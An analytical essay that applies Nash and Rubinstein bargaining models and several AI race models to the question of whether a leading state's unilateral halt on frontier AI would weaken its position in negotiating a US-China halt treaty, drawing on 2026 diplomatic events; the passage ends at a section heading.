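# Outside Options and Shifting Power in Bargaining Models of AI Treaties

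## What a halt treaty would settle, and the two bargaining questions

A halt treaty is an agreement under which states stop or cap the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners who fear that AI could escape human control have drafted proposals for one. The United States and China are central to these proposals because American companies build the most capable systems and Chinese companies come next. A leading state could also halt development at home before its rival agreed to anything. Economists and political scientists use bargaining theory to study how parties divide gains and why they sometimes fail to agree. The theory can also help work out how such a unilateral halt would affect the treaty negotiations.

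Critics object that stopping first gives away leverage. A rival that already has the halt it wanted has little reason to offer anything in return, and it may use the time to catch up. President Donald Trump told CBS in November 2026, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Another objection is that the terms hardly matter, because AI could shift power so fast that no treaty would hold. The theory behind this worry, which the Los Angeles Times says prevails among the large American AI companies, is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, will own a technology that improves itself and leaves all competitors behind. A government that believed this would be tempted to break a treaty just before AGI came within reach, and would suspect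 its rival of planning the same.

The two objections are somewhat at odds. If no treaty can hold, the leader has little leverage to lose, since leverage could only secure promises that wouldn't be kept. If some treaties can hold, the terms matter and the first objection needs an answer. This leaves two questions: how a halt by the leader changes what the rival will concede, and whether the bargain would last once power began to shift. John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein developed the theories that bear on the first question, and James Fearon and Robert Powell developed those that bear on the second.

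### What the treaty would contain

One detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance.

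The central rule limits the size of training runs, which Scher and colleagues measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to rule out new models of a size that Chinese and American companies had already trained by 2025. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

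A cap on computing alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what takes about 81 times as much computing today. Their proposed treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions against states that defied the rules, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, which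 could take decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors, and cede the American technological lead. They also write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to sign, so they offer a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures.

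Other phased plans, such as *A Narrow Path*, put national measures before the treaty. A leading state that followed this order alone would spend some time in the position the critics warn about, with its own development stopped while its rival's continued. Scher and colleagues expect a lone American pause to do little for safety, as they think it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That judgement leaves open how the pause would affect the negotiations.

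### What there is to divide

Call the leader A and the rival B. In practice A is the United States and B is China.

Both would share the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, but they may not value it equally. Four people who attended a 2024 meeting between American and Chinese officials in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits "as being a trap". If B doesn't value safety much, A will have to offer something else.

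A's advantage is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues propose banning new large training runs while keeping current applications in use, so A would presumably retain its better existing models but lose the chance to widen the gap. How much of its lead survived would depend on where the negotiators set the ceiling and when it took effect.

B has asked most openly about chip access. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under American export licences, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting computing power in data centres abroad. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. If he is right, more H200 licences would be a weak concession, and A would have to offer better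 chips. But those chips would be worth less to B under a treaty that capped what anyone could train on them.

Inspection burdens both sides. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips, and governments would interview AI researchers, of whom perhaps thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. Each side would want to inspect the other closely while revealing little about itself. Finally, the treaty would settle side payments, which could be money, trade terms, security guarantees, or access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues suggest such access as an inducement for reluctant states.

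B can be behind and still bargain strongly over all this. The Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Chinese negotiators plead that their country lags and win allowances for being behind, along with larger concessions. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity talks. This is the American account of those deals, and Chinese officials might well remember them differently.

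### Fallback, surplus and the commitment problem

An everyday example introduces three terms used in the rest of the argument. A baker earns $60,000 a year on her own, and a man she might take on as a partner earns $30,000 in another job. Together they could make $110,000.

Each side's fallback is what it gets without an agreement, which is 60 for her and 30 for him, in thousands. The surplus is the value of agreement minus the two fallbacks, or 110 − 60 − 30 = 20. If they split the surplus equally, she gets 70 and he gets 40. If his other job had paid 55, the surplus would have been −5, and no division of the 110 could have given both of them at least their fallback.

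Now suppose she gives up a catering contract before the talks begin, so that she would earn only 50 alone, while the partnership would still make 110. The surplus rises to 30. An equal split then gives her 50 + 15 = 65, five less than before, and gives him 45. This example illustrates the critics' complaint about stopping first. The result depends on the equal split and on his fallback staying the same. A halt by A could well change B's fallback too.

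A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a bargain but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Suppose the partner must learn the baker's recipes in his first year. After that he could earn 60 in a shop of his own, and competition from him would cut what she could earn alone to 40. The surplus is now 110 − 40 − 60 = 10, and an equal split gives her 45 and him 65. Compared with never having hired him, she gains 10 in the first year and loses 15 every year after. He could promise to keep to the original terms, under which both would be better off than with no deal. But she knows he will have a reason to reopen them, so without a court to enforce the promise she may refuse to take him on.

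States have no such court above them. Scher and colleagues foresee a version of the problem in their own treaty, where leaders might weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. Verification and exit rules are meant to keep leaders from facing that choice.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

American and Chinese officials have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. Their only earlier substantive agreement came in November 2024, when both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in 2026 after the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems.

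Expectations for the September summit in Washington were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump saying beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". The outcome went a little further. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI, with the next meeting due by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents but did not make clear which incidents would count.

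Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought this might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries could bear, according to the US government broadcaster Voice of America. He added that China remains near enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up. In bargaining terms, that belief raises B's fallback, so B would demand more to sign.

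In November Trump sounded more open to rules. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want regulations that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness*).

Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar noted that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).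 Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit, also in Shenzhen, that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, links to an 11 November item about the dialogue's launch, which is thin evidence. On 1 December, days before Trump was due to see Xi again, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official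 says* (2026) also reported that a memorandum to prevent military accidents, a far more modest document than a halt treaty, was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

### Results that depend on assumed payoffs

Bargaining models show what follows if the parties value the outcomes in certain ways, and different valuations can reverse the answer. The models cannot predict what these governments will do.

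In an invented example, a treaty between governments A and B is worth 100 in total and removes all risk of catastrophe. A race that ends safely is worth 70 to A and 40 to B, which is more in total than the treaty because nobody forgoes any benefits. Catastrophe is worth zero to both. Each government's fallback is worth the value it gets from a safe race multiplied by its own estimate of the chance that the race ends safely.

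| A's estimate of catastrophe | B's estimate of catastrophe | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 68.6 | 39.2 | −7.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 63.0 | 36.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 52.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 2% | 56.0 | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 20% | 68.6 | 32.0 | −0.6 |

If the two governments share one estimate of the chance of catastrophe, a deal becomes possible once that estimate passes about 9.1%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which would barely be enough with these payoffs. But the payoffs count catastrophe as zero, and extinction is arguably much worse. If catastrophe counts as −100 for each side, the threshold falls to about 3.2%. The last two rows show that, with these numbers, a worried leader and a calm rival can reach a deal, while a calm leader and a worried rival cannot, because the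 leader (A) has more to give up.

Public remarks give only hints about which row is closest to the truth. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Trump said after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins". If he meant that literally, he would put A's prize from the race far above 70. The models also treat each state as a single bargainer with settled preferences, but A's payoffs could change during the talks. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trump has said he would work with them on safeguards, and at least one Democratic representative wants to pause advanced AI development altogether.

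## Nash bargaining: how a halt moves both sides' fallbacks

In the baker's example, giving up the catering contract left her 5 worse off because the partners split the surplus equally, but the example gave no reason to expect an equal split. In 1950, John Nash, a mathematician at Princeton, worked out when to expect one. His theory shows how much A would lose from a lower fallback, but we need a model of the AI race to tell whether a halt would lower A's fallback at all.

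### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to gain. He gave every outcome a utility for each person, a number that expresses how much that person wants it. (The numbers are scaled so that someone facing a gamble cares only about the average utility.) He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He then looked for a rule that would pick one outcome and meet some plausible conditions. Textbooks usually count four:

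- Efficiency: the two never settle on an outcome if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the outcome stays the same if someone measures one person's utility in different units or from a different zero.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that they would have passed over anyway does not change what they choose.

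The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the outcome with the largest value of (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), where u is what each side gets from the agreement and d is its fallback. If one side gains almost nothing over its fallback, the product is close to zero, so the rule avoids very lopsided bargains.

The gains need not be equal, though. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money, and the best swap gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If both also had money and valued it equally, they would make the swaps that produced the largest total gain, 18, and then use cash to leave each with 9. In treaty talks, trade terms or access to AI infrastructure would have to replace cash, but they would be imperfect substitutes because some, such as an export licence regime, can't be divided the way cash can.

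Suppose side payments work well enough that A and B have a fixed total, S, to divide. Their two gains then always add up to the surplus, S − d_A − d_B. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. For A that is

u_A = d_A + (S − d_A − d_B)/2 = (S + d_A − d_B)/2.

The equal split does not depend on Nash's particular conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of them and derived a different rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. With a fixed total, the most either side could gain is the whole surplus, so this rule also gives each side half of it.

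The formula contains the fallbacks only as a difference, d_A − d_B. A's share drops by 5 if A's fallback drops by 10 or if B's rises by 10, and the terms don't change if both rise by 10. Showing that a halt weakens A's bargaining position therefore means showing that it lowers d_A − d_B, which depends on how the halt affects both fallbacks.

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent, which fits AI badly. Rival AI developers do affect each other without consent, because A's racing endangers B and A's halt gives B a better chance of winning. So there is no single fallback to use in the formula, and anyone who applies it has to say what each state would do if the talks failed. Nash's sequel, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), covers more general games and also models the steps of the negotiation as a game.

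### Three ways a halt could move the fallbacks

Let the treaty be worth 100 in total. In the first row of the table, neither side has halted. In the second, A's halt lets B catch up. In the third, the halt mainly lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both.

| Case | Fallbacks (A, B) | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt yet | 40, 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Halt lets B catch up | 25, 35 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
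| Halt lowers shared risk | 50, 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The second row shows the critics' case. The surplus is still 40, so a deal is as attractive overall as before. But the gap has gone from +20 to −10, a swing of 30, and A's share falls by half of that, from 60 to 45.

In the third row A's terms don't change, but each side would lose only 10 if the talks failed, down from 20. That makes the deal more vulnerable to unexpected costs. Suppose inspections and forgone business cost 25 more than expected, so that the treaty is worth only 75. With no halt there would still be a surplus of 15, enough for the two sides to sign. After the halt the surplus would be −5, and there would be no deal. The halt leaves A better protected if the talks fail, but it also makes failure more likely.

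In the extreme case, the surplus disappears. Before any halt, B's reward for signing includes A's restraint, which makes B safer and stops A from pulling further ahead. Once A has halted, B gets both benefits without signing. The treaty can then add only B's own halt and some assurance that A won't resume. If B's halt is worth less to the two of them together than B loses by halting, no side payment can make both better off. With fallbacks of (60, 40), for instance, they would split the 100 as in the first row, but each would get the same amount without a treaty. This assumes B expects A's restraint to continue if the talks collapse. Restraint that lasts only while the talks do is an inside option, and it affects the terms differently.

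### A race model in which halting helps the leader

These numbers are invented, so they can't show which row is realistic. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that gives some purchase on the question. They wanted to know when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, whatever its rival did. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026 without peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has five variables:

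- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and economic size rolled into one number, with 0 for parity.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost C is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for each state, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
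- The technological uncertainty σ is how unsure everyone is about what building superintelligence takes. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost certainly wins.
- The safety level s is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

The 0.85 stands for a 15% risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe. The choice is a judgement, and other values would be defensible.

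If both states race, or both pause, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that pauses while the other races pays for its caution in speed. The algebra works out as if it had lost 0.15 of capability, so a leader that pauses alone competes with a lead of Δ − 0.15. State i, facing state j, then expects

EU_i = Pr(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + Pr(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

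The first bracket is the value of winning, allowing for the chance that i loses control of its system. The second is the value of losing, allowing for the chance that j loses control of its system. Only the winner's safety level matters, because only the winner's system gets built.

Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause because catastrophe would be so damaging. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In Trust, both pausing and both racing can last, since each state would pause if it were confident that the other would. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

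This example uses Δ = 0.3, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2. Roussel and colleagues use the same values of σ and W, which they label "informed enemies". The payoffs below are calculated from their published formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| | A's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 95% | 15% | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| A pauses, B races | 82% | 2.7% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
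| A races, B pauses | 99% | 14.8% | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Both pause | 95% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

By pausing alone, A raises its own payoff from 0.51 to 0.76. It still wins 82% of the time, and it never loses control when it wins. A safe win is therefore slightly more likely than in a race, where A wins more often but loses control in 15% of its victories. With these numbers, halting strengthens A's fallback, contrary to the critics' premise.

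Pausing alone worsens A's terms even though it improves A's fallback. The model has no side payments, but one can add them by letting the two states divide the total from a joint pause, which is 1. The Nash split then gives A (1 + 0.51 + 0.26)/2, or about 0.88, if the fallback is a race, and (1 + 0.76 − 0.10)/2, or about 0.83, if the fallback is A's lone pause. The lone pause adds 0.25 to A's fallback but 0.36 to B's, because B escapes most of the danger from a racing A and has a better chance of winning. To reach these splits, A would have to pay B about 0.07 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The surplus from a deal shrinks from 0.75 to 0.14.

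Without side payments, the effect is harsher. A joint pause is worth 0.05 to B and a race is worth −0.26, so B would sign while A was still racing. Once A has paused, B would refuse to sign because it gets 0.10 by carrying on alone.

### Whether B would believe the threat to race

The figure of 0.88 depends on B believing that A would race if the talks broke down. But in this model A does better by pausing, whatever B does. If B races, A gets 0.76 by pausing and 0.51 by racing. If B pauses, A gets 0.95 by pausing and 0.54 by racing. B does better by racing, whatever A does. These are the conditions for Subversion. If B worked through the same numbers, it would expect A to pause even without a treaty, and would already be bargaining from the second fallback. A's halt would then not weaken A's bargaining position.

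The threat would get A better terms if A could commit to it. Suppose each state had to announce in advance what it would do if the talks failed, and was then bound to do it. B would announce that it would race. Racing would hurt A, but announcing it would still be A's best choice, because that keeps the gap between the fallbacks at 0.77 instead of 0.66.

In practice, the American threat to race is probably quite believable. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins everything suggests that the US government would race because it wants to, and that it doesn't see its payoffs as they are in the model. A unilateral halt would be strong evidence that the government had changed its mind, and B would adjust its demands.

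### How the result changes with A's lead

The conclusion is sensitive to the size of A's lead, so the next table repeats the calculation for one lead smaller than 0.3 and one larger, keeping everything else the same. In a race, the smaller lead would give A a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 0.3 would give it 95%, and the larger lead 99%.

| A's lead (Δ) | A's fallback: race → lone pause | A's share: race → lone pause | Surplus after the pause |
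|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 → 0.76 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.02 |

When A's lead is small, the critics are right on both counts. A pause gives B the better chance of winning and makes A's fallback and terms much worse. A pause starts to improve A's fallback at a lead of about 0.17, but it starts to improve A's terms only at about 0.37. By then, A is so likely to win safely on its own that the treaty adds almost nothing. If the uncertainty σ is doubled and the lead stays at 0.3, a pause still raises A's fallback, from 0.39 to 0.58, and lowers its share, from 0.77 to 0.70.

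The table doesn't show which row describes the United States today, because Roussel and colleagues don't convert the capability gap into months or chips. A real lead would also shrink during a halt.

### What if the two states disagree about catastrophe?

The loss from catastrophe, C, has little effect on the terms as long as both states put the same number on it, because it lowers both fallbacks equally and cancels out of the gap between them. With a lead of 0.3, A gets either 0.88 or 0.83, and both figures are the same whether C is 1 or 3. C does affect the surplus, and once it reaches about 3.9, B prefers to pause if A is pausing. A's halt would then lead B to pause without a treaty, and A would get 0.95, more than it could have obtained in bargaining by threatening to race.

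Halting first therefore works best when the rival fears catastrophe enough to follow. Roussel and colleagues think governments have come to see catastrophe as increasingly harmful since 2023, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the same model, they concede that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

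The model gives both states the same C. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect differing beliefs to matter. Suppose A puts C at 4 while B thinks the danger is imaginary and puts it at 0. The average is still 2, so the surplus is unchanged, but A now fears the race far more than B does. Under the Nash split, A gets only 0.58 if it bargains from a race and 0.78 if it halts first. Halting helps because it removes most of a danger that only A minds, so B can no longer use that danger to extract concessions. With the other settings unchanged, halting first becomes better for A whenever its estimate of C exceeds B's by more than about 0.87.

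If B is the more worried state, A loses more from a halt. With C at 1 for A and 3 for B, A's share falls from 1.03 to 0.86. (A share above 1 means B accepts a deal worth slightly less than nothing because a race would be much worse.) It is hard to tell which state is more worried, because public remarks by Chinese and American officials point both ways and may not reflect what either government privately believes.

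### How a pause in the model differs from a halt

The model's biggest weakness here is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as in a race, and the superintelligence it builds is perfectly safe. That amounts to slow and careful development. Under a halt treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, nobody would win while the treaty lasted.

A leader that really stopped would lose more ground to a racing rival than the 0.15 that the model deducts, which would lower A's fallback. If A lost more than about 0.25 of its 0.3 lead by halting, its fallback would drop below the 0.51 that it expects from a race, and the critics' premise would hold. A system built after a pause might also still carry some risk, which would make the lone pause worth less to A than the 0.76 in the table.

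The model is also one-shot, so each state chooses once and the race ends when someone builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that a real race would be a sequence of moves, in which a state might pause for a while, then hurry once more caution added little safety and its rival was getting close. They add that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. Winning safely would then not protect A from an unsafe system built by B, and the estimated fall in the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 2.7% would be too optimistic.

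### Other race models and what they assume

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams each have a level of capability and choose a safety level. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A successful project is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards it, so at full enmity (e = 1) a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

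Enmity matters a great deal. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and capability varies over the same range as safety, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster at full enmity and zero at half that enmity. When the teams can observe each other, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it would choose a safety level of 0.3, so the 0.85 that Roussel and colleagues assign to a racing state looks high. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is always lowest when no team knows anyone's capability. This is a difficulty for a treaty that relies on inspection, although inspectors could in principle check compliance without revealing how far along each side was.

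Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the race is a trust dilemma, meaning that each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so. They reason from the premises of those who want to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other power, then rivals have cause to attack the project before it finishes, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and even a controlled system would give a handful of people enough power to end American democracy. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each state 10 and mutual racing gives each 1. A state that restrains itself alone gets 0 and its rival gets 2. (The printed table fits their text only if one reads the column player's payoff first.)

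With these payoffs, halting alone lowers A's fallback from 1 to 0 and its Nash share from 10 to 9. This loss is small, and A might avoid it altogether, because a rival that saw A halt would do better to halt too, getting 10 rather than 2. Distrust could keep the rival from halting, but it would have to be severe. These payoffs imply that a state should halt if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

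The weak point is how bad each outcome is assumed to be relative to the others. Katzke and Futerman treat domination by a rival and loss of control as equally bad for a state, and show that this can push it towards racing. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, so it builds one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar assumption in another race model but describes it as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Under that more realistic ranking, defeat is more bearable, which raises the expected value of racing. The same paper notes that breaking an agreement could then become somewhat more tempting where the risk of catastrophe is low.

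*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the assumptions least favourable to a unilateral halt. Exactly one of two countries builds AGI and gets a first prize, while the other gets a smaller second prize. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by cutting back on safety, and if either accelerates, both lose an amount c. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If (0.5 − x) times the difference between the prizes is greater than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

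With prizes of 100 and 20, c = 10 and x = 0.25, each side expects 50 if both accelerate and 60 if both hold back. A treaty is therefore worth 120 in total, and with a race as the fallback, the Nash split gives each side 60. If A holds back alone, the fallbacks become 30 for A and 70 for B, so A's share falls to 40 and B's rises to 80. The surplus is 20 in both cases. As in the second row of the S = 100 table, A's restraint benefits B without making anyone safer.

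The two models disagree about A's fallback because they attribute risk to different sources. For Roussel and colleagues, the danger comes from whoever wins, so a cautious leader that usually wins makes the world much safer. For Abraham and colleagues, it comes from any country that rushes, and one reckless country is enough to create all of it. The RAND assumption looks closer to the truth for a complete halt, since a leader that has stopped building can't keep a racing rival from winning. Scher and colleagues' view that a lone American pause would do little for safety is consistent with this. The RAND assumption may still be too pessimistic, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the risk lowered each country's payoff by 20 when both raced and by 10 when only one did, A's restraint would lower its fallback by 10 instead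 of 20. A's share would still fall from 60 to 40, because the extra safety benefits B just as much.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. With the prizes above and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any round, mutual restraint is stable if the restrained path earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while both governments think AGI is far off, which is also when they have the least reason to negotiate about it. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which presents another RAND model, found that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

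In the RAND model, the two countries want the same thing, so the model may overstate how much bargaining power the United States would give up by halting. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. If China valued frontier models less, it would gain less from an American halt, and its fallback would rise by less. Chinese firms that depended on copying American advances might lose from the halt.

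## Alternating offers: when a weaker fallback changes the terms and when it does not

Nash's formula has one fallback for each side, but a state in talks has at least two: what it gets while the talks go on, and what it gets if they end. Economists who model negotiations offer by offer find that these affect the terms differently. In some of their models, A can lose much of its fallback and still get the same deal.

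### Rubinstein's game

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who have to agree on how to divide a pie. The game goes like this:

1. A proposes a division.
2. B accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. If B refuses, one period passes and B makes a proposal, which A can accept or refuse.
4. They keep taking turns, with no last round. If they never agree, both get nothing.

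Players lose by waiting because a unit that arrives one period later is worth only δ now, where δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain each player's best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This requirement rules out bluffs. B can threaten to refuse anything below 90% of the pie, but A will ignore the threat if B would do better by accepting less when the time comes.

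Suppose that whoever makes the proposal ends up with a share x of a pie of size 1. If B refuses A's offer, B becomes the proposer one period later and gets x then, which is worth δx now. So A offers B exactly δx, B accepts, and A keeps 1 − δx. But A is the proposer, so what it keeps must also equal x:

x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% and the other side 47.4%. With δ = 0.5, the split is two thirds to one third. If the players exchange offers quickly, little value is lost between offers, so δ is close to 1 and each gets about half.

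This derivation assumed that every proposer gets the same share, so other equilibria might exist. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there are none. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any equilibrium and m the least. A responder can't expect more than δM from refusing, so a proposer can always secure at least 1 − δM. A responder can also count on at least δm from refusing, so no proposer gets more than 1 − δm. Combining these bounds gives M ≤ 1 − δ(1 − δM), which simplifies to M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Then m is at least 1/(1 + δ), so M and m are equal and only one outcome is possible.

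### How a costly halt affects patience

If the two sides have different discount factors, the first proposer, A, gets (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B). Let r_A and r_B be their rates of impatience, meaning the rates at which each side discounts the future. When the time between offers is very short, 1 − δ_B is roughly r_B times that interval, and 1 − δ_Aδ_B is roughly (r_A + r_B) times it. The interval cancels, and A's share becomes

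r_B/(r_A + r_B).

If a halt makes A twice as impatient as B, then r_A = 2r_B and A gets one third of the total, or about 33 out of 100, instead of the 50 it would get if both were equally patient. Both sides would still get zero if they never agreed, so A's loss comes entirely from its greater impatience.

A halted leader might well be in a hurry, since its lead would shrink every month until B signed. But if A was impatient mainly because each month of racing carried some risk of catastrophe, halting would remove part of its reason to rush. B faces much of the same risk and might become more patient too, in which case their shares would hardly change.

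The split is much more lopsided if each side loses a fixed amount per round of delay, instead of a fraction of the pie. Rubinstein showed that the side that loses less per round then gets almost everything, because it can always outwait the other, however small the difference. Suppose the pie is worth 100, A proposes first, and B loses 2 per round. If A loses 1 per round, it gets all 100. If A loses 3, it gets only 2. Nobody should expect a treaty's terms to depend on so small a difference, but some losses from a halt, such as the revenue that companies forgo each month, do look more like fixed amounts than like a shrinking pie.

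B may not know how much A is losing from a halt. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Admati and Perry in which a side that refuses an offer can choose how long to wait before making its own. Suppose again that the treaty is worth 100 and that B loses 2 for each month of delay, while A loses either 1 or 10. If B thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A is losing 10 a month, it opens by demanding everything. An A that is losing 10 accepts at once. An A that is losing 1 refuses, waits ten months, and then proposes to keep everything, which B accepts. Ten months is just long enough to convince B, because an A losing 10 a month would use up the whole 100 by waiting that long. The result depends on particular assumptions about how B interprets a delay, and the all-or-nothing outcomes are extreme. Still, a leader could plausibly show that a halt was doing it little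 harm by being visibly relaxed about when the talks ended.

### When a threat to leave matters

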